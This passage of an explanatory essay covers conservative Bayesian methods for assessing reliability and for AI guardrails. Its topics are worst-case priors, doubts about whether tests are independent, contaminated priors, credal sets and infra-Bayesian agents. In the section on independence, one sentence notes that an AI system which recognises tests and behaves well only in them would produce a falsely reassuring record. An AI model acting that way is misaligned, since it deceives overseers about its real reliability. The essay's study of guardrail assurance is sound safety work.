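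confidence that X ≤ p ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With ε = 0.0001, p = 0.001 and 1,000 successful tests, the town can be about 96% confident in its claim if θ is 0.9, and 71% confident if θ is 0.5. To reach 95% confidence, it needs about 830 successful tests if θ is 0.9 and 3,270 if θ is 0.5. A standard statistical test that uses no prior needs about 3,000.

The result still depends on θ. If the engineer is overconfident and her 90% should have been 50%, the town's 96% should have been 71%. Also, no number of tests can support a claim stricter than ε, since all the probability she assigned may lie exactly at ε.

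### Driverless cars

A justified prior opinion is most useful where tests are expensive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Without a prior, the answer is 275 million miles, according to a RAND study. A developer that is already 90% confident that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one that is 10% confident needs 476 million.

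To support a stricter claim, of 4.12 fatal events per billion miles, the 90% confident developer needs about 186 million miles without a fatality, but 3.9 billion if there has been one. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one fatal event in 10¹⁵ miles. After a fatality, the opponent moves the developer's 90% probability from ε to this limit, where a fatality is almost impossible, so the accident counts almost entirely against the claim. The opponent can do this because the developer said only that its cars were very safe.

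### No prior is worst for every question

A guardrail usually needs the probability that the next action will cause harm. For the valve, this is the posterior mean of X, and the worst prior for it is different. Before any tests, that prior puts the engineer's remaining 10% on a valve that always fails, so the risk is 10%. A hundred successful tests rule out such a valve. The worst prior then puts the 10% on a failure probability of about 0.0104, and the risk falls to 0.05%. After 1,000 successful tests, the risk is 0.014%.

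Using this prior for the town's original claim would be a mistake. After 100 tests, it gives 96% confidence that X is at most 0.001, while the correct worst case is 91%. A town that required 95% would wrongly accept the valve. Zhao and colleagues warn that such errors are always optimistic. This follows from the definition of the worst-case prior, since any other prior gives at least as much confidence.

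### More detailed statements

Experts can often state more than one belief about how likely software is to fail. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) covers an expert who divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and gives each range a weight. It derives the smallest probability, under any prior with those weights, that the software will handle its next m demands, given its past successes and failures. The prior that produces this minimum again puts each range's weight at a single point. As the ranges become narrower, the result approaches that of a complete prior.

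They compare the method with a uniform prior, which makes all failure probabilities equally likely. With that prior, software must handle 4,602 demands without failure to have a 99% chance of handling the next 46. When they keep only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, the software needs 46,861 successes for the same chance. Most of the apparent evidence in the first calculation came from the uniform prior's shape inside the ranges, which nobody had justified.

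With too few ranges, the method may give no assurance. If the expert uses only two and the software has failed once, the worst-case probability of future success is zero, however many successes there have been. Under the worst-case prior, software in the lower range is perfect, which the failure refutes, and software in the upper range almost always fails. To avoid this, the expert needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. Salako and Muhammad say that the best way to elicit such partial statements is still an open question, and suggest also letting experts give a range for each weight.

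### Doubts about independence

The formula for the valve assumes that the tests are independent, but they might not be. The town may have run them all in clean water on warm days, or the test rig may miss some failures. An AI system that recognises tests and behaves well in them would produce the same kind of record. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for this by giving some weight to the possibility that successes and failures cluster. In the extreme case, the tests all succeed or all fail, so a valve with a failure probability just above 0.001 has a 99.9% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

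Suppose the engineer takes one percentage point from her remaining 10% and gives it to this possibility. The worst-case confidence that X is at most 0.001 becomes:

| Successful tests | Tests certainly independent | 1% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 97.1% |
| 30,000 | over 99.99% | 81.8% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.4% |

Beyond a certain point, more successes make the town less confident. A valve that fails once in 10,000 uses would probably have failed by then, and the engineer never claimed that it was better than that, so clustering explains the perfect record better. Salako and Zhao prove that, in their model, confidence always declines to zero if there is any suspicion that one success makes another more likely. Suspecting instead that a success makes a failure more likely next time has no noticeable effect.

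Even a very small prior doubt that tests are independent can greatly weaken a reliability guarantee. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider software that has passed 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the software's failure probability is below 0.000047. A prior doubt of 0.35% raises that bound about 2,000-fold, to 0.1.

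Simple software may be flawless, and an expert who can justify some confidence in that avoids the decline. If she is 70% sure that the software is perfect and has a 1% doubt about independence, her worst-case confidence rises towards 98.6% and stays there. A few failures can also help, because a mixture of successes and failures rules out perfect clustering. Confidence can then approach 100% after enough further successes, if the initial doubt was not too large.

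### Contaminated priors

Experts may also have a complete prior that they do not fully trust. Berger examined this case in 1990. The analyst keeps most of the stated prior but lets a share c of the weight lie anywhere:

(1 − c) × stated prior + c × any other prior

Statisticians call this a contaminated prior. Suppose a harmful model has a stated prior weight of 0.001, and the data are half as probable under it as under the other models. Its posterior probability is then about 0.05%. With 5% contamination, the worst case puts the whole 5% on the harmful model, which raises its prior weight to 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.051 and its posterior probability to 2.6%.

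The operator of the water main estimated the risk of a burst at 0.8%, below the guardrail's 1% threshold. With 5% contamination, all of it on the weak joint, the risk rises to 3.3%. Even 0.5% contamination raises the risk above the threshold, so the operator's approval depends on trusting the stated prior almost completely.

These figures apply when contamination is limited to the three listed models. If it can fall on any model, the 5% can go to a far-fetched theory that fits the records and predicts that harm is certain, which raises the risk to about 8.5%. The analyst therefore needs an agreed list of serious models, as with the ratio test. Contamination is useful when that list is sound and only the weights are in doubt.

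### Credal sets and Knightian uncertainty

All the sets of priors in this section are credal sets. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) defines a credal set as a nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Kosoy and Pathak trace the idea to Daniel Ellsberg's work in 1961. Isaac Levi named it, and Peter Walley developed a general theory. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that choosing the action with the best worst-case average follows from natural assumptions about preferences.

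Instead of averaging their priors, the operator and the inspector could use a credal set containing both priors and every mixture of them. Updating each prior in the set gives a risk between 0.8% and 10.6%, and a cautious guardrail uses the upper figure. Averaging would give a single number but hide the disagreement. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) states that having a correct credal set is a weaker condition than having a correct prior, so the conclusions are weaker too.

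A credal set can represent Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody expresses as a single probability. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model in a guaranteed safe AI system to represent both Knightian uncertainty and ordinary probability, and they say that finding a satisfactory way to do this is a key challenge. Their definition allows a single world model, a distribution over several, or a set of them.

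They apply this to human behaviour. The world model can list a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. In the water network, someone may or may not open a fire hydrant while the pumps are at high pressure. The engineers don't need a probability for this if the water main is safe either way. If the main is safe only while the hydrant stays shut, they have to lock the hydrant, restrict the pumps or estimate the probability that someone will open the hydrant.

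### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, extends this approach to agents that learn and act over time. It addresses the problem that the true model may not be among the hypotheses by allowing each hypothesis to be a partial description. One hypothesis might be that the joint is weak and the alarm goes off on between 5% and 25% of days, without assigning weights to the rates in that range. The rate could even change from day to day. The main with a good seal, whose alarm goes off on 10% of days, fits this hypothesis. Data can still count against it, for instance if the alarm goes off on half of all days. This would supply much of what Bengio and colleagues want from partial explanations, although at least one hypothesis must still be true in what it specifies.

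An infra-Bayesian agent can use prior weights where it has them and assume the worst case elsewhere. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that its updating rule differs from Bayes' rule. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent keeps a record of the value its plan would have had in them. Without this record, a change in the worst case after an observation could make the agent abandon a plan it had been right to adopt. If the agent has no Knightian uncertainty, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

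The computations can be hard. Kosoy and Pathak, whose work ARIA helped to fund, study a learner that repeatedly chooses an action while an adversary picks the outcome's distribution from a credal set. The learner does not know which credal sets apply. Its shortfall is the gap between its reward and the reward that somebody who knew them could guarantee. In one special case, where the constraints are linear, they give an efficient method whose total shortfall over T steps grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. Several small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases probably doesn't exist.

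The method would also make a poor guardrail on its own. It learns by trying actions that look good under its current, deliberately optimistic estimates, whereas a guardrail has to evaluate an action before anyone tries it.

### The price of caution

Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious in a game with two arms. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary weights for which arm was better but no weights for whether the world was risky. They compared it with Bayesian agents that always chose the action with the highest average reward. The table gives the median regret, which is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world.

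| Share of worlds that are risky | Bayesian agent's prior for a risky world | Bayesian agent | Infra-Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

When the prior was badly wrong, the Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. It seems to have avoided the better arm almost every time. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad the catastrophe is and how wrong the prior could be, so a designer choosing between the two agents still has to judge the prior.

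As the set of priors widens, a guardrail may block nearly everything, as it did in the exploding bandit when α was close to zero. An agent that picks the action with the best worst case can always choose something. But if some theory in its set makes every action equally disastrous, all the worst cases are the same and the rule gives no guidance.

A deeper objection is that caution can't replace knowledge. Suppose a guardrail must decide whether to approve code, and its models don't distinguish sound code from code with an undiscovered security flaw. Both have the same worst case, so the guardrail must either block all code or let the flaw through. Widening the set of models doesn't help.

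Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial reply. The world model can be incomplete, since how much detail it needs depends on the safety specification and on where people use the system. Engineers can also combine precise models of machinery with much looser models of people. This works well for the relief valve, which protects the main whatever the neighbours do. It works less well for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because the harm depends on what people do with the advice, and a set that covers all human behaviour includes people who misuse that advice.

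Salako and Muhammad reply to the complaint that a worst-case answer of zero is too conservative. In their view, the method is only as conservative as the expert's limited beliefs and the observations make it, so a useless answer means that the evidence has not excluded a bad possibility. That is right, but it is little help to someone who has to act before better evidence arrives. The results for driverless cars are more encouraging, because the worst case with a strong prior opinion required only a quarter of the miles in the RAND study. That reduction depends on having good reasons for the opinion and millions of similar miles to test it on.

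Worst-case and ordinary estimates can also be combined. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, used conservative Bayesian inference for an underwater robot's catastrophic failures, for which there would be almost no data. For common events, they asked for a range for each probability and a range for how many observations the expert's opinion was worth. Suppose an expert puts a probability between 10% and 20%, and values this opinion at 10 to 50 observations. If the event then occurs 15 times in 100, the range narrows to between 13% and 17%. If it occurs 60 times, the range moves to between 43% and 56%, which is wider than the original range. The robot therefore becomes more cautious when its experience contradicts the experts, without assuming the worst about every event.

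A wide range can also show which evidence is worth collecting. For the water main, the risk range of 0.8% to 10.6% reflects disagreement about a single joint. If the town digs up the joint and finds it sound, the risk falls to between 0.28% and 0.35%, and the guardrail can allow the extra pressure under either prior.
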